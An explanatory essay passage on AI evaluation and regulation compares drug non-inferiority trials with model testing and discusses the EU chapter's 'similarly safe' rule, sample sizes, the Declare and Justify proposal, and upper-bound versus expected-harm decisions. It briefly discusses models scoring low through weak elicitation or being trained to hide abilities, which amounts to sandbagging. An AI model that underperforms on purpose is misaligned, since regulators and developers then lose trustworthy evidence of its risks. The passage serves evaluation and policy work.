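Drug trials count outcomes such as heart attacks, whereas most AI evaluations count successes on test tasks, and nobody has measured how those tasks relate to real harm. A developer may also update a model's weights or tools within weeks of the evaluation, while a drug company can't change a pill after the trial without asking the regulator.

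In both fields, sloppy work makes a test easier to pass. If many patients in a non-inferiority trial stop taking their medicine, the two groups look alike. Similarly, a capable model can get a low score because of weak elicitation. Drug regulators therefore ask for evidence that the trial could have detected a difference if there was one. Before giving any credit for a low score, an AI regulator could ask the lab's testers to recover a known ability from a model that researchers have trained to hide it.

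The EU chapter contains something close to a non-inferiority test. A developer may skip some requirements if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Among other conditions, the new model's scores must be no higher than the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error", and the developer must leave a wide enough safety margin for measurement error. The European Commission gives no figure for either margin.

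Suppose the reference model solves 12 of 40 tasks and the new model solves 13 of another 40 drawn in the same way. The new model scores 2.5 percentage points higher, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 18 points lower to 23 points higher. If both models really solve 30% of tasks, a developer would need about 1,300 tasks per model to have an 80% chance of showing that the new model is at most 5 points more capable. Giving both models the same tasks would reduce that number, perhaps by a lot.

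### Stating and defending the assumptions

Nuclear engineers and drug companies have to defend their methods before a regulator accepts their bounds. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes the same for AI. Developers would publish the assumptions behind their evaluations and justify each one, and outside experts would review the justifications. Development would stop if the evaluations revealed unacceptable danger or if the justifications were missing or inadequate.

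For an existing model, they name three main assumptions: that evaluators have considered every relevant way the model could cause harm, that a model that fails the test tasks would also fail the dangerous ones, and that elicitation was adequate. Claims about future models require further assumptions, such as that precursor abilities appear well before the dangerous ones.

The proposal fits the reporting template in the previous section, where outside experts would examine the rows based on judgment. The lab would have to explain why it thinks that better elicitation at most doubles the odds, or that suspicious scenarios are at most ten times as risky as the rest. The experts might accept the factor of two for a criminal group and reject it for a foreign intelligence service.

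Its second reason for stopping is strict. For high-risk systems, Barnett and Thiergart want development to continue only if the assumptions hold "with very high probability", but they see no clear way to show full elicitation for a model that acts on its own. Applied literally, the rule would probably stop work on the most advanced models today, whatever their test scores. Some people would welcome that result, while others would reject the rule because of it. A regulator could require developers to publish and defend their assumptions without the automatic halt, though developers would then have less reason to take the review seriously.

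### Upper bounds against expected harm

The case for deciding by the upper bound is strongest when the harm would be severe and irreversible, because a regulator can later lift a mistaken block but can't undo a pandemic. Developers also know more about their models than regulators do and can afford the tests, so it makes sense for them to bear the burden of uncertainty. The EU chapter endorses the precautionary principle for risks on which the scientific data are still too poor for a complete assessment.

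The objection is that the rule can block a useful model only because too little is known about its risk. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 billion, and each of two models would bring $5 billion in benefits.

| | Best estimate of the chance of catastrophe | Upper bound | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1% | 10% | $1 billion |
| Model B | 4% | 5% | $4 billion |

A regulator that accepts upper bounds of up to 5% would allow model B and block model A, although B's expected harm is four times as large. The regulator blocks A because its risk is less well understood. This may happen often with new kinds of models, including ones that would help doctors or protect networks. Blocking A may not reduce the total risk if people keep using an older, worse model in the meantime.

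Someone who decides by expected harm weighs the whole range of possibilities, but the upper bound still matters because the average can depend heavily on it. Model A's 1% might combine a 90% chance that the risk is 0.1% with a 10% chance that it is 10%. The 10% risk then accounts for more than nine tenths of the expected harm. If the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion instead of $100 billion, the expected harm is about $11 billion, and both approaches block model A.

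Regulators can also use expected harm to judge when more testing justifies the delay. Suppose three more months of tests would reveal for certain which case is true, but would forfeit a quarter of the benefits. For the $1 trillion catastrophe, testing first is the best choice, worth about $2.5 billion on average. Blocking the model for good is worth nothing, and releasing it now has an expected loss of about $6 billion. For the $100 billion catastrophe, immediate release is better, worth $3.9 billion on average compared with $3.3 billion for testing first.

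All of this depends on the 10% chance of the bad case, which a confidence interval cannot provide. Someone has to judge it, and a developer who wants to release the model will be tempted to judge it low. If the developer said 1% instead, the expected harm of the $1 trillion catastrophe would fall to about $2 billion, and release would look worthwhile. An upper-bound rule is harder to manipulate this way when the bound comes from sampling. For catastrophic risks, the bound usually depends on judgment too, so the advantage is smaller.

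A regulator could compromise by setting two limits, like the FDA's for diabetes drugs. It could let vetted customers use a model once its upper bound is below the looser limit, and allow general release once further evidence brings the bound below the stricter one. The EU chapter already lists gradual access as a possible safeguard. Gradual access wouldn't work for open-weight models, because their developers can't limit who uses them, or for a model that could do serious harm inside the company before any customer had access.
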